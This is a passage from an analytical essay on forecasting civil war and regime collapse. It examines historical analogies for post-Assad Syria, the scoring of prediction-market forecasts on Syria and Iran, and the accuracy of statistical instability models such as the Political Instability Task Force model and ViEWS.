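Forecasting from a base rate would have done worse than either crowd. A forecaster who always gave Assad a 5 percent chance of falling in the next three months would have scored 0.90 in the last quarter of 2024, though their average since 2012 would be an excellent 0.02.

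### The countries people compared with Syria

Kingsley's *Revolutions swept the Middle East in 2011. Will Syria's end differently?*, from December 2024, described two outcomes among the four Arab countries that lost their rulers in 2011–12. Rival militias fought for control of Libya and Yemen and divided both countries, while new strongmen eventually took over in Egypt and Tunisia.

The comparison with Libya relied on the number of armed groups. Besides Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), Kingsley listed a Turkish-backed force in the north, a Kurdish-led alliance in the east and local militias in the south, some led by the Druze minority. If minorities did not trust the new government, their militias might fight to keep it out. In the University of Melbourne's *Q&A*, the political scientist Derek McDougall similarly saw no force able to govern the whole country.

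Kingsley thought Assad's commanders might prove decisive, as the old regime's generals had in Egypt. But Egypt's army remained intact after removing Mubarak, whereas Syria's had just collapsed as the rebels advanced. The comparison with Tunisia suggested a slow return to one-man rule. That took ten years in Tunisia, so nobody can test the comparison yet.

People who cited post-2003 Iraq were usually thinking of what happens to the losing side. The American occupation authority purged members of Saddam's Baath Party and disbanded his army, and many former officers joined the insurgency. Sharaa's government likewise dissolved Syria's army and Baath Party in January 2025. In both countries a minority sect had dominated the old security forces, but Iraq's Sunni Arabs were a larger share of the population than Syria's Alawites, and they were fighting a foreign army.

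The comparison with Afghanistan relied on the victors' ideology and the speed of their advance. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021 after the government's army collapsed within days. Violence then fell sharply, although the local branch of the Islamic State bombed the Taliban and religious minorities. The Taliban also excluded women from most of public life. An analyst thinking of Afghanistan would therefore worry about how Damascus would use its control, whereas one thinking of Libya would worry that it could not control its militias.

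Syria's 13 years of war could also support opposite forecasts. Some of the analysts Kingsley consulted expected the rifts from the war to widen. Sanam Vakil of Chatham House thought those years had given Syrians time to organize and plan for a transition, which Egyptians had lacked in 2011.

*Hope and Fear in Syria*, written just after Assad's fall, claims more generally that the most likely outcome of any civil war is another civil war. Taken literally, this is wrong, at least for the period Suhrke and Samset's recount covers, when about half of the countries had no second war. Countries that have had a civil war are more likely than others to have another, which may be all the writer meant.

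Pardee Institute's *Only Time Will Determine Syria's Fate* summarizes Collin Meisel's argument for caution about celebrating Assad's fall. Meisel pointed to Germany's decision to help Lenin return to Russia in 1917. This took Russia out of the First World War, but the Soviet state Lenin founded helped defeat Germany in the Second. The analogy is a reason to doubt confident forecasts, but it doesn't help predict whether HTS would govern well or badly.

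### The argument that Syria was worse off than Libya

Wehrey and Boduszyński (2025) compared Syria with Libya in more detail than most in *What Syrians Can Learn From Libya's Revolution*, published that February. They had seen the aftermath of Libya's revolution firsthand and thought Syria faced far greater difficulties. Like Chatham House two months earlier, they contrasted Syria's long and ruinous war with Libya's short one. They added that Syria's population was larger and more divided by language, religion and region, that its war had produced the largest displacement of people this century, and that terrorist groups and militias had taken over large areas.

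If these differences determined the outcome, Syria should have done worse than Libya. Wehrey and Boduszyński did not draw that conclusion, because they blamed Libya's collapse largely on two early decisions.

One mistake was to punish almost everyone connected with the old regime. In 2013 Libya's interim parliament passed an "isolation law" that barred broad categories of people from political and economic life, including many with only slight links to Gaddafi. The law divided Libyans into winners and losers and helped bring on the civil war that followed. The recommendation for Syria was to hold fair trials that judged people by their conduct, and to keep ordinary bureaucrats in their jobs.

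Libya's other mistake was putting the militias on the state payroll. Thousands of young men who had never fought Gaddafi joined up for the salary, and militia commanders became warlords while the regular army and police stayed weak. Wehrey and Boduszyński wanted Syria to recruit former rebels as individuals instead of absorbing whole factions. They opposed disarming everyone at once because the army and police were too weak to take over security.

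The essay is more useful than a simple warning about Libya because it names decisions that readers can check. Syria passed no law as sweeping as Libya's isolation law, although dissolving the army put many thousands of men out of work. The new government came closer to Libya's mistake with militias. Many factions joined the defence ministry as units under their existing commanders, and some of them took part in massacres within weeks. But they did not set up a rival government, whereas Libya's militias had helped to do so by the end of 2014.

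The essay gave no probability or deadline, and its caution that analogies are "fraught with pitfalls" makes it hard to score. Its argument also rests on the untestable belief that different decisions would have saved Libya. Libya's leaders may have paid the militias because they had no force strong enough to refuse them, in which case the payments resulted from the same weakness that led to war.

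### What happened in Syria

The first large outbreak of violence came three months after Assad's fall. On 6 March 2025 gunmen loyal to him ambushed security forces on the Mediterranean coast, where many Alawites live. Over several days, government troops, allied factions and armed civilians then killed Alawites, many in their homes. A Syrian government inquiry counted 1,426 dead, most of them civilians, as well as 238 soldiers and security officers killed.

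In July, fighting between Druze militias and Bedouin in the southern province of Sweida drew in government forces, some of whom executed Druze civilians. Israel bombed the defence ministry in Damascus, and the government pulled its troops back. Within about a week, the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group, had counted more than 1,100 dead, roughly 800 of them fighters or government personnel. Kingsley had described this mechanism, in which a minority's militias resist a government they do not trust. But none of the past cases commonly used as analogies included a neighbour that would bomb the capital to protect a minority.

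A wider war had seemed most likely in the northeast. In December 2024 the Moshe Dayan Center divided the Syrian conflict into five wars. Assad's defeat had ended the main one, but Turkey and its Syrian allies were already attacking the Kurdish-led Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF) again. In January 2026 the Syrian army drove Kurdish fighters out of parts of Aleppo, then took Raqqa and Deir ez-Zor within days as Arab members of the SDF changed sides. By the end of the month Kurdish leaders had agreed to merge their forces and administration into the state. In December, according to Naharnet's *Syria president vows to rebuild country, two years after Assad's fall* (2026), their leader Mazloum Abdi was a presidential adviser and spoke of Kurds helping for the first time to shape the country's future.

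The Islamic State kept attacking but did not take a city. The government blamed it for a suicide bombing that killed 25 people at a Damascus church in June 2025, though another jihadist group claimed the attack. In December 2025, a gunman killed two American soldiers and an interpreter near Palmyra. Some Islamic State prisoners escaped during the fighting in the northeast. By early 2026, about 15 months after Assad's fall, Lawfare was discussing the end of the American military presence, which removed one of the group's main opponents.

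Sharaa's government has behaved less like the Taliban than the comparison with Afghanistan suggested. It joined the international coalition against the Islamic State in November 2025, and the United States and Britain took HTS off their lists of terrorist groups. But the government also gave the president wide powers for a five-year transition and held only an indirect election for parliament. In assessments that Carnegie Endowment (2025) collected a year after Assad's fall, one scholar suggested that the government hoped to offer economic revival in exchange for limited political participation, and that this revival depended on a security agreement with Israel.

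Dalatey (2026), in *Syrians brave winter cold to celebrate two years since Assad's fall*, described thousands of people celebrating the second anniversary in cities still scarred by war, amid "the hardships of a fragile transition".

### Whether it counts as civil war

The table roughly applies the datasets' definitions to the events of 2025, using the figures for the coast and Sweida. It does not show how the datasets themselves coded those events.

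| Rule | Syria in 2025 |
|---|---|
| UCDP armed conflict: 25 battle deaths in a year | Yes |
| UCDP onset: a restart after at least one inactive year | No, for the conflict over who governs |
| UCDP war: 1,000 battle deaths in a year in one conflict | Borderline |
| Correlates of War: 1,000 battle deaths in twelve months, with the government taking part | Borderline |
| Political Instability Task Force: 1,000 deaths in total, including repression | Probably |
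| Collapse of central authority over half the population and territory | No |

The fighting on the coast, which killed 238 soldiers and officers, easily passes the 25-death threshold if coders accept the gunmen as an organized group with a political aim. But it continued the old conflict over Syria's government, so a forecaster who predicted no new conflict was technically right, even though more than 2,500 people died in two outbreaks of violence that year.

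The borderline results depend on how UCDP would classify the deaths in Sweida. Adding the roughly 800 fighters and government personnel killed there to the 238 killed on the coast gives just over 1,000. UCDP would combine them if the Druze militias were fighting over who governs Syria. If the militias wanted autonomy for their province, UCDP would treat the fighting in Sweida as a separate conflict over territory, and neither conflict would reach 1,000 on these figures. Some of the dead in Sweida were also killed in fighting between Druze and Bedouin, which UCDP would class as a non-state conflict. Civilians killed in the massacres count as victims of one-sided violence, so they are not included in either total.

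None of this met the looser test applied earlier to the six Arab countries, which was a national war over who governs. The January 2026 offensive came closest, but it ended within weeks and left the government stronger.

### Forecasts of deaths and of continued war

Good Judgment Open's *Between 1 December 2024 and 28 February 2025, how many total fatalities* (2024) asked how many people would die in Syria's conflicts and protests, using figures from ACLED, an organization that records political violence. ACLED had counted 1,598 deaths in the same months a year earlier. The answer was between 3,000 and 4,499, and the crowd's final forecast gave that range a 68 percent probability. The forecast's squared errors across all ten possible ranges add up to 0.14, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2. Spreading the probability evenly would have scored 0.90.

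That result is less impressive than it looks, because by the end forecasters were mostly reading a running total of deaths. The correct range became the crowd's favourite only on 8 February, when three-quarters of the period had passed. The period also included the week of fighting that brought Assad down. It closed on 28 February, six days before the killings on the coast began, so an accurate forecast of deaths that winter gave no warning of the worst violence of the spring.

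*Will the Syrian civil war continue (for more than 6 months)*, on Manifold, where people bet play money, came closer to what people wanted to know. For a yes, the original rules required armed conflict between several factions, with parties and dynamics similar to those of the existing war, to last more than six months after Assad's fall. The answer would be no if conflict "significantly diminishes". In June 2025, after the six months had passed, the question's creator called the rules contradictory and replaced them. Under the new rules, only a complete stop to the fighting would have counted as a no at six months. Guerrilla warfare would count as conflict, terrorism would not, and one-sided mass killing was debatable.

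The prediction market *Will the Syrian civil war continue (for more than 6 months)* was at 46 percent early on and later at 30 percent, with about 20 people trading. A forecast of 30 percent scores 0.49 if the answer is yes and 0.09 if it is no. Turkey's allies and the Kurdish-led forces kept fighting for several months after Assad fell, and there were battles as well as massacres on the coast and in Sweida. A judge could defend a yes under the revised rules or say under the original ones that the conflict had greatly diminished, so the score would depend more on the judge than on the forecaster.

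Another Manifold question, *Predictions about Syria in 2026*, gave an 18 percent chance that Syria would split into more than one state by the end of the year and a 15 percent chance that it would suffer a genocide. A split is fairly easy to judge, but people could dispute for years whether a genocide had taken place.

### What two years without a national war imply

The new wars in Libya, Yemen and Sudan all began more than two years after the ruler fell, so Syria's record so far doesn't show that it will avoid a new war.

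The estimate reached earlier from the six Arab cases and a broad base rate was about 30 percent for a major new war within five years. If the risk were the same every year, a country that got through two years without one would have a remaining risk of

1 − (1 − 0.30)^(3/5) = 0.19.

But if these wars never start in the first two years, Syria has not yet passed through any of the dangerous period, and its risk is still 30 percent. A forecaster who relies mostly on the Arab cases should stay near 30 percent, while one who relies on the broader pattern, in which the danger is greatest soon after a war ends, could reasonably go somewhat below 19 percent.

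Events in the northeast are a reason to choose a number towards the lower end. The Kurdish-led army there, which was outside the state's control, was the most obvious parallel to Libya's brigades or Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, and it has agreed to merge with the state's forces. But Libya's militias also formally joined the state, so the agreement matters only if the Kurdish-led units start taking orders from Damascus.

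### How likely did people think it was that Iran's regime would fall?

The joint American and Israeli attack on Iran began on 28 February 2026 and killed the Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Polymarket* (2026), traders on the real-money prediction market Polymarket soon gave the regime a 17 percent chance of falling by 31 March, 36 percent by 30 June and 47 percent by 31 December.

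Arab News' *How long can Iran's regime fight on?* (2026) reported that a contract on the regime's fall was priced at 55 percent on the day of the attack and 13 percent in early June. It gave the deadline as the end of 2027, but the contract was almost certainly Polymarket's *Will the Iranian regime fall before 2027?*, whose deadline is 31 December 2026. With an extra year for the regime to fall, 55 percent would have been a considerably more cautious forecast. Orrery's *Will the Iranian regime fall before 2027?* put the same contract at 23 percent in late April.

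| Date of price | Chance of collapse by 31 December 2026 | Reported by | Brier score if the regime survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 55% | Arab News | 0.30 |
| Early March | 47% | Crowdfund Insider | 0.22 |
| Late April | 23% | Orrery | 0.05 |
| May | 17% | Polymarket | 0.03 |
| 8 June | 13% | Arab News | 0.02 |

Most of the fall from 47 to 13 percent could have come from the passage of time, without traders changing their minds about Iran. In early March they gave the regime a 64 percent chance of surviving until the end of June and an 11 percent chance of falling in the second half of the year. If a trader with those views learned only that the regime had survived through June, they would put the chance of it falling in the second half at 11/64, or about 17 percent. The price in early June was not far below that.

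Two of the early deadlines have passed. The 17 percent forecast for March scored 0.03, and the 36 percent forecast for June scored 0.13. Orrery's *Will the Iranian regime fall by September 30?* tracked another contract, which stood at 2 percent in August. The regime survived that date too.

Improve the News' *Will the Islamic Republic of Iran Experience Regime Collapse by 2027?* collects other predictions. On 21 March, the commentator Victor Davis Hanson expected the regime to fall in "two, three, four weeks". Neil Stone expected it to fall before the Iranian New Year on 20 March. Both were wrong. Daniel Byman, a specialist on terrorism, called regime change possible but unlikely. J.P. Morgan gave a 65 percent chance of "collapse or irreversible degradation", but no one can score that forecast without first deciding what counts as irreversible degradation.

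On 7 December 2026, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that talks had stalled despite a memorandum the two countries signed in June to end the war. They were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than at first, and the United States was blockading Iran's southern ports. In November, the Israeli researcher Danny Citrinowicz told a radio station that Iran had food shortages, perhaps for the first time. The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian regime collapse unlikely during war even amid food shortage, expert says* reported that he did not expect people to take to the streets while the military threat lasted, because the security forces would slaughter them as they had in January. He thought "the real event" would begin once the threat had passed.

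### Iraq, Libya and Syria as guides to Iran

Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran... A Story Similar to Iraq's* (2026) compared Iran with Iraq after its 1990 invasion of Kuwait, rather than with Iraq in 2003. In 1991 an American-led coalition bombed Iraq for more than five weeks and drove its army out of Kuwait, but did not march on Baghdad. Saddam crushed the uprisings that followed and ruled for another twelve years. The article appeared in June, after Iran's regime had survived the heaviest bombing, so anyone choosing a comparison by then could pick one that fitted what had happened.

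Libya in 2011, Iraq in 2003 and Syria in 2024 are more relevant to what might follow a collapse in Iran than to whether one will happen. Rebels took the capital in Libya and Syria, and a foreign army took it in Iraq, but Iran in 2026 faced neither. The political scientist Mohammed Hafez, whose predictions Improve the News also lists, said in March that removing the regime would require troops on the ground.

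Iran's own past gave a better indication of how its leaders would behave. The Atlantic Council's *Why Iran has not folded yet* (2026) traced their determination to the Iran–Iraq War of 1980–88, in which many of them had served. It predicted that they would fight back before giving in, but also said that time was not on their side. Mina (2026), in *Survival Is Not Strength*, noted that analysts had repeatedly taken crises as signs that the Islamic Republic was nearly exhausted, and that every forecast of its imminent collapse had failed. Mina added that some authoritarian systems have looked stable for a long time before a sudden crisis, which describes Syria in 2024 quite well.

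Several writers made conditional forecasts of what would happen if Iran's regime fell. Annahar's *The end of an era?* warned of bloodshed at home and turmoil in the region, but suggested that splits within the security services might shorten the upheaval. The NUS Middle East Institute's *As Iran Teeters, Factionalism, Instability, and Extremism Loom* described reports that thousands of Iraqi militiamen had entered Iran to help suppress protests. If those reports are true, a collapsing regime would already have foreign fighters on its territory, as Assad's did.

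It is better to leave Iran out of the base rate for civil war after regime change unless the Islamic Republic itself falls. Downes and Monten count the forcible removal of a state's effective leader as regime change, so Khamenei's death could already qualify on a literal reading. Civil war follows within ten years in more than 40 percent of such cases. But neither of Downes's two mechanisms, a shattered army or a leader who answers to a foreign patron, applies to Iran. Its security forces stayed intact, and its clerics, not the attackers, chose Khamenei's successor.

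### Splitting the forecast in two

A forecast of civil war after the regime's collapse combines two judgments:

P(collapse and civil war) = P(collapse) × P(civil war given collapse).

In March 2026, an analyst might have combined Polymarket's 47 percent chance that the Iranian regime would collapse that year with a 25 percent chance, based on the broad reference classes, that civil war would follow within five years. Multiplying the two gives about a 12 percent chance of both. An analyst who was sure that Iran would follow Libya's path might have used 90 percent instead of 25 and reached 42 percent.

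To estimate the total risk of civil war, the analyst also has to include wars that break out while the regime survives:

P(civil war) = P(collapse) × P(civil war given collapse) + P(no collapse) × P(civil war given no collapse).

This second path, civil war without collapse, is easy to forget. Suppose the risk of civil war is 3 percent if the regime survives, which is an invented figure. If the chance of collapse is 47 percent, the total risk of civil war is about 13 percent, with 11.8 points from collapse and 1.6 from the second path. If the chance of collapse is 13 percent, the total is about 6 percent, with 3.3 points from collapse and 2.6 from the second path. Under Polymarket's rules, the regime survives if it loses territory to rebels but still administers most of the population, so a war like Syria's in its early years would probably count as the second path.

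Market prices can sometimes be used to estimate how likely an outcome is if a regime falls. Improve the News lists an 8.9 percent chance in early May, from the prediction market Kalshi, that Iran's regime would collapse and Reza Pahlavi, the last shah's son, would become head of state before 2027. The chance of collapse on Polymarket was then 19 percent. Dividing the first figure by the second implies a 47 percent chance that Pahlavi would take over if the regime fell. This is only approximate, because different people trade on the two sites under different rules. A similar pair of contracts, one on collapse and one on collapse followed by civil war, would give the chance of civil war if the regime fell, which is the probability that analysts of the aftermath most need.

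### Why the second factor stays untested

While the Islamic Republic stands, nobody can score a forecast of what would follow its fall, whether an analyst said 25 percent or 90 percent.

Scoring the product of the two probabilities doesn't solve this. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of collapse at 47 percent and the chance of civil war after a collapse at 25 percent, while another puts them at 13 and 90 percent. Both products are about 12 percent, so if the regime survives, both analysts score 0.014, although they disagree widely about how dangerous its fall would be. And if two analysts agree on the chance of collapse, the one who thought civil war more likely to follow gets the worse score when no collapse happens, even if that analyst understood Iran better.

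Betting has the same problem. In a conditional bet, traders get their money back if the condition is not met, so they gain little from careful research into what would follow an unlikely event. For the same reason, someone who wants to make a political point can move the price at little risk.

The condition in a conditional forecast may be met only years later. In 2012 many people warned that Alawites would face revenge if Assad fell. Nobody could check this until he fell more than twelve years later, and the killings on the coast took place within three months. They are some evidence for the warning, but by 2025 Syria had been through years of war that the forecasters had not seen, and the war itself had given many people motives for revenge. A forecast about what would follow a collapse in Iran in 2026 may likewise apply poorly to a collapse in 2035.

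The words "if the regime falls" also cover very different events. An officers' coup might leave the army intact, while a revolt in several border provinces might split it. Suppose the risk of civil war is 10 percent after a coup and 80 percent after such a revolt. An analyst who thinks a coup is four times as likely as a revolt will put the overall risk at 24 percent, and one who thinks they are equally likely will put it at 45 percent. If the regime then fell in a coup, what followed would test only the 10 percent estimate and leave the analysts' disagreement about the likelihood of a coup largely unsettled.

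Researchers could instead test analysts on many countries at once and score only the cases where a regime fell. They would need about 30 independent cases to tell whether a forecaster who says 25 percent is more accurate than one who says 57 percent. If each regime had a 13 percent chance of falling in the period, the chance Polymarket's traders gave Iran's in June, getting 30 cases would take forecasts for about 230 countries in crisis. There are fewer countries than that in the world, so researchers would have to collect forecasts over many years. The regimes that fell would also mostly be the weaker ones, so a good record on them might not carry over to a state as strong as Iran.

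## Do statistical models forecast these outcomes better?

Researchers test statistical models by scoring their forecasts for many countries at once. The best models separate risky countries from safe ones fairly well, but most of the countries they flag as risky stay stable in the forecast year, because new wars are rare. It is unknown whether models forecast better than a good historical analogy. None of the tests described here compared the two on the same cases, and none was limited to countries whose ruler had just fallen.

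### Weights on many features

With a reference class, each past case is either in or out. A model gives every country a score built from several features instead. Many models use logistic regression:

log odds of onset = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The x's are features such as the type of regime, and the b's are their weights. A computer finds the weights that best fit the recorded outcomes. Because the features add up on the logarithmic scale, they multiply the odds. Suppose a full autocracy has a 0.5 percent chance of instability in a given year, or odds of 1 to 199, and a different type of regime multiplies those odds by 37. The odds become 37 to 199, a probability of about 16 percent. If state discrimination against a minority multiplies the odds by a further 1.9, the probability rises to about 26 percent.

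This makes a close match for Syria less necessary, because the model estimates the weight on each feature from all the countries in the data. But the forecaster has to assume that a feature multiplies the odds by the same factor in Syria as in Zambia, unless the model includes extra terms that let the factor vary. Someone also still has to decide which countries and years to include, so the reference class problem remains.

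### The Task Force model

The best-known model of this kind comes from the Political Instability Task Force, which the CIA funds. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues reported in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010) that the model distinguished countries heading for instability from stable ones two years ahead, with over 80 percent accuracy.

"Instability" here is as broad as the Task Force's "state failure", so it includes adverse regime changes as well as civil wars. Goldstone and colleagues found 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003 in countries with more than 500,000 people. New episodes began in only 1.9 percent of country-years (one country observed for one year), so they used a method from medical research on rare diseases. They compared each onset with three randomly chosen stable cases from the same region and year. If an African country became unstable in 1969,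 for example, they compared its 1967 data with data from three other sub-Saharan countries that were stable from 1965 to 1971. This gave them 117 usable onsets and 351 controls, and they repeated the comparison with two more sets of controls.

They tried many variables and kept four. The table shows how each one changes the odds of instability two years later.

| Feature | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
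| Regime, compared with full autocracy: partial autocracy | 6.4 |
| Regime: partial democracy with factionalism | 37 |
| Regime: partial democracy without factionalism | 6.2 |
| Regime: full democracy | 2.7 (not statistically significant) |
| Infant mortality at the 75th percentile instead of the 25th | 6.6 |
| Armed conflict in four or more bordering states | 22 |
| State-led discrimination against a minority | 1.9 |

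Factionalism means polarized, winner-take-all competition between blocs, as in Thailand before its 2006 coup. Its multiplier is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from about 14 to 101. The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the people who code factionalism take political violence into account, so the model may partly be using violence to predict violence. When Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of protest and violence, the regime effects hardly changed, which answers much of the objection.

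Neural networks did not do substantially better than the four-variable model, and the same four variables worked about as well for civil wars alone. The researchers had expected to need a complicated model, with different variables for different kinds of instability. When they used data from four years before the outcome instead of two, accuracy fell only to about 75 percent.

Goldstone and colleagues also imagined an analyst who had the model in 1994 and used it to rank every eligible country by risk for each of the next ten years. Of the 21 onsets that followed, 18 occurred in countries that the model had placed in the riskiest fifth. This test was harder than the matched comparison because it included nearly all countries, but it was not blind. Although the analyst estimated the weights from earlier data only, Goldstone and colleagues had chosen the four variables using data up to 2003,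 and a real analyst in 1994 might have chosen others.

### Why 80 percent accuracy can mislead

"80 percent accurate" sounds as though a flagged country has an 80 percent chance of instability. It actually combines two other figures. Sensitivity is the share of onsets that the model flags, and specificity is the share of stable cases that it leaves unflagged. If both are 80 percent and the base rate is b, then

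P(instability given a flag) = 0.8b ÷ (0.8b + 0.2(1 − b)).

With a base rate of 2 percent, 1,000 country-years contain 20 onsets. The model flags 16 of them, but it also flags 196 of the 980 stable country-years, so only about 8 percent of its 212 flags are correct.

| Base rate | Chance of instability if flagged | If not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 0.5% |
| 11% | 34% | 3% |
| 25% | 57% | 8% |

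The results of the ten-year test were close to those in the first row. The model flagged 251 country-years, and 233 of them stayed stable, so 7 percent of the flags were correct. The flags were still informative, because instability was about 24 times as common among flagged cases as among the rest.

The middle row shows how much a broad definition can improve results. *A Global Early-Warning System for Political Instability Using Machine Learning* (2026) counts 662 instability events in 5,830 country-years, a rate of 11 percent. With sensitivity and specificity unchanged, 34 percent of a model's flags would be correct under that definition, more than four times the share under a definition with a 2 percent base rate.

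The last row uses a base rate of 25 percent, which is roughly how often civil war breaks out within five years in a country whose ruler has just lost a civil war. A flag multiplies the odds by four (0.8 ÷ 0.2) whatever the base rate, so odds of 1 to 3 become 4 to 3, or 57 percent. The same flag therefore justifies much more concern after a revolution than in an ordinary year.

But the 57 percent doesn't apply to a Task Force flag, which covers a single year. A 25 percent risk over five years is about 5.6 percent a year if the risk is constant, and a flag would raise that to about 19 percent. Reaching 57 percent requires a model that can identify, with 80 percent accuracy, which countries will have a war within the next five years.

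The accuracy might not carry over to countries whose rulers have recently fallen, either. These countries tend to share the features that lead a model to flag a country, so it could flag most of them, including those that stay peaceful. If specificity fell to 50 percent while sensitivity stayed at 80 percent, the chance of war in a flagged country would be 35 percent instead of 57 percent.

Judging the model over a single year can also make it look worse than it is, because many countries that counted as false alarms in one year became unstable in a later one. Fourteen of the 21 onsets came from the riskiest tenth of countries. That tenth amounts to about 125 country-years, so its annual risk was 11 percent. At that rate, 45 percent of such countries would become unstable within five years. Goldstone and colleagues followed countries over time and found a similar figure, with almost half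 having an onset within five years of entering the top tenth.

Their paper also reports that 87 percent of cases in the riskiest tenth of the matched samples became unstable two years later. This figure is easy to misuse because a quarter of the cases in those samples were onsets by design, compared with about one in fifty in the world.

Nine of the 21 onsets on the Task Force's list were only adverse regime changes, such as those in Belarus in 1995 and Zambia in 1996, so a correctly flagged country did not always experience bloodshed.

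### Significant variables that forecast poorly

Unlike much of the research on civil war, the Task Force did not choose variables mainly by statistical significance. Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) argued in *The perils of policy by p-value* that large studies of conflict had produced many statistically significant results but little accurate guidance about where conflict would start.

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose half of 7,500 country-years have some feature that doubles the yearly risk of war from 1 percent to 2. With so many observations, that difference would be statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.001. A forecaster who flagged every country with the feature would catch two-thirds of the wars, but 98 percent of the flags would be wrong. A low p-value gives us confidence that the feature is related to war, but a feature can be related to war and still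 be a poor guide to which countries will have one.

Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, tested this on the model from one of the most cited studies of civil war, by James Fearon and David Laitin. They used the model's probabilities for 1999, the last year of its data, to calculate each country's cumulative risk over the next ten years. Nigeria's risk, for instance, rose from 15 percent in 2000 to 54 percent in 2004, when a conflict began there.

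The 1,310 country-years they tested contained 40 onsets. When they counted any probability above 50 percent as a forecast of war, the model caught two onsets and raised no false alarms. With a 10 percent cutoff, it caught 15 onsets but raised 245 false alarms. With a 5 percent cutoff, it caught 24 and raised 495. The average Brier score was 0.03, about the same as a forecaster would have scored by giving every country the actual onset rate of 3 percent.

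The test was harsh, since by 2009 the forecasts relied on ten-year-old information. Ward and colleagues also acknowledged that Fearon and Laitin had been trying to explain civil wars, not forecast them. Still, Fearon and Laitin's model did worse than the Task Force's even on the same historical data, correctly classifying 69 percent of civil war onsets compared with 81 percent. Mountainous terrain, one of the model's variables, illustrates the difference between explaining and forecasting. It may help explain why some countries have long insurgencies, but it never changes, so it can't help predict when one will start.

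Brier scores are low for almost any sensible forecast of rare events, including the Task Force's. In its ten-year test, forecasting the average rate for every country would have scored 0.0166. Forecasting 7.2 percent for flagged countries and 0.3 percent for the others, the rates actually observed, would have scored 0.0158. That is only 5 percent better, even though the model put 18 of 21 onsets in the top fifth. A government deciding where to send monitors would care more about the ranking than the Brier score.

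### Whether the accuracy lasts

A model fitted to the past works only while the causes of instability stay roughly the same. In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found that the Task Force model's predictive power varied greatly over time. It was highest in 1995–2004, the years Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test, and relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which occurred in autocracies the model rated as fairly safe, did not account for the whole decline.

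An analyst can re-estimate the weights every year, as the Task Force's own test did. This would correct for gradual change, but it would not help if a feature the model leaves out became important. Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the drivers of instability change over time, which is a serious problem for anyone applying weights, base rates or analogies from the Cold War to a revolution in the 2020s.

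They found similar weaknesses in other models, including one that the peace researcher Håvard Hegre and colleagues used in 2011 to forecast armed conflict over the coming decades. However, PRIO's *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?* separately checked the forecasts for the first nine years, 2010–2018, and found them reasonably accurate overall, though they did worse on low-level conflict than on major wars and missed some important regional shifts.

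The two verdicts are easier to reconcile if we distinguish forecasting that a country will be in conflict from forecasting that a new conflict will start. Hegre's model forecast whether countries would be in conflict, which is easier because wars tend to continue. Suppose 30 of 160 countries are at war, and over the next year four of those wars end and four begin elsewhere. Someone who predicts no change will be right about 152 countries, or 95 percent, but will miss all four new wars.

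The political scientists Lars-Erik Cederman and Nils Weidmann doubt that better methods can overcome such difficulties. In a 2017 essay in *Science*, summarized in the University of Konstanz's *Essay in Science on conflict prediction*, they argue that history is too complex and the data too poor for prediction to work outside a very limited scope. Conflict forecasters were more hopeful the same year in PRIO's *Being Policy Relevant in Peace Research means Forecasting*, pointing to enormous recent progress.

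Robert Blair and Nicholas Sambanis reported in 2020 that a model based on theories of escalation forecast civil wars better than models built without theory. In *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict* (2021), Beger, Morgan and Ward found several important mistakes in the analysis. Blair and Sambanis defended their conclusion in a reply. When models differ by only a few points, which one scores higher can depend on how accuracy is measured.

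### The months after a ruler falls

The Task Force model is poorly suited to the aftermath of a violent revolution because it forecasts only the start of an episode, and most of the aftermath is counted as part of the same episode as the revolution. Goldstone and colleagues merged events in the same country into one episode if fewer than five years separated them. Iran's revolution and the violence that followed it form a single episode from October 1977 to December 1992. Nicaragua's 1979 revolution and the Contra war that followed also form one episode. Libya's 2014 war would belong to the episode that began in 2011, so it would not count as a new episode for the model to forecast.

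A country that had a peaceful transition to democracy could stay in the data, because such transitions do not count as instability. But the most important variable may then have no value, because it relies on regime scores from the Polity dataset, which does not define them for years when a country is in transition. Goldstone and colleagues put the few such cases in a separate category and found that it had no significant effect.

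The models also rely on old data. With a two-year lead, a forecast for Syria in 2025 would use data from 2023, and one for 2026 would use data from 2024, when Assad ruled until December. The first forecast based on a full year of Sharaa's government would be for 2027. Infant mortality changes too slowly to reflect a ruler's fall, and annual variables can't capture an event from the past week, such as a militia refusing an order.

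Slow-changing indicators were not much use before the Arab uprisings either, as Margolis (2012) pointed out in *Estimating State Instability*, published in the CIA's journal. In 2010 the Failed States Index rated 118 countries as more at risk than Tunisia and 111 as more at risk than Libya. Egypt and Syria were rated as more at risk than those two, but nearly 50 countries still ranked above each of them. The ratings measured current weakness, so they are a less direct test than the Task Force's forecasts. Margolis also objected that a general warning about Libya would not have helped governments decide whether to prepare for repression, a coup or a civil war, a criticism that applies to both the ratings and the forecasts.

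Event data are more current. Computer programs or human coders turn news reports into records of who did what to whom, where and when. Ward and colleagues trace the growth of such data to the 1990s, when electronic news and cheaper computing made automatic coding practical. They used monthly data to forecast crises six months ahead and reported few missed events or false alarms. After a revolution, forecasts from a model with event data could change within weeks of clashes between factions or attacks on officials.

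Event data depend on news coverage, which changes when a ruler falls. Foreign reporters arrive and local papers may escape censorship, so reported clashes can increase even if actual clashes do not. A forecaster would have to compare several sources to tell whether violence had actually increased. Some of the recorded events are also the early stage of the violence being forecast, which leaves less time to prevent it.

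### ViEWS and the benchmark of no change

Researchers at Uppsala University and PRIO run ViEWS, the most developed public system of this kind. Every month it forecasts deaths from armed conflict for each of the next 36 months. It covers countries worldwide and, in Africa and the Middle East, squares of land about 55 kilometres across.

ViEWS has also organized competitions. PRIO reports that teams from several disciplines had to submit forecasts for the first one by September 2020, covering October 2020 to March 2021. Nobody could tune a model to fit this main period because it had not happened yet. The teams also made forecasts for 2017–2019, for which the outcomes were already known.

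The teams forecast changes in the number of deaths in Africa, measured as

change = ln(later deaths + 1) − ln(current deaths + 1).

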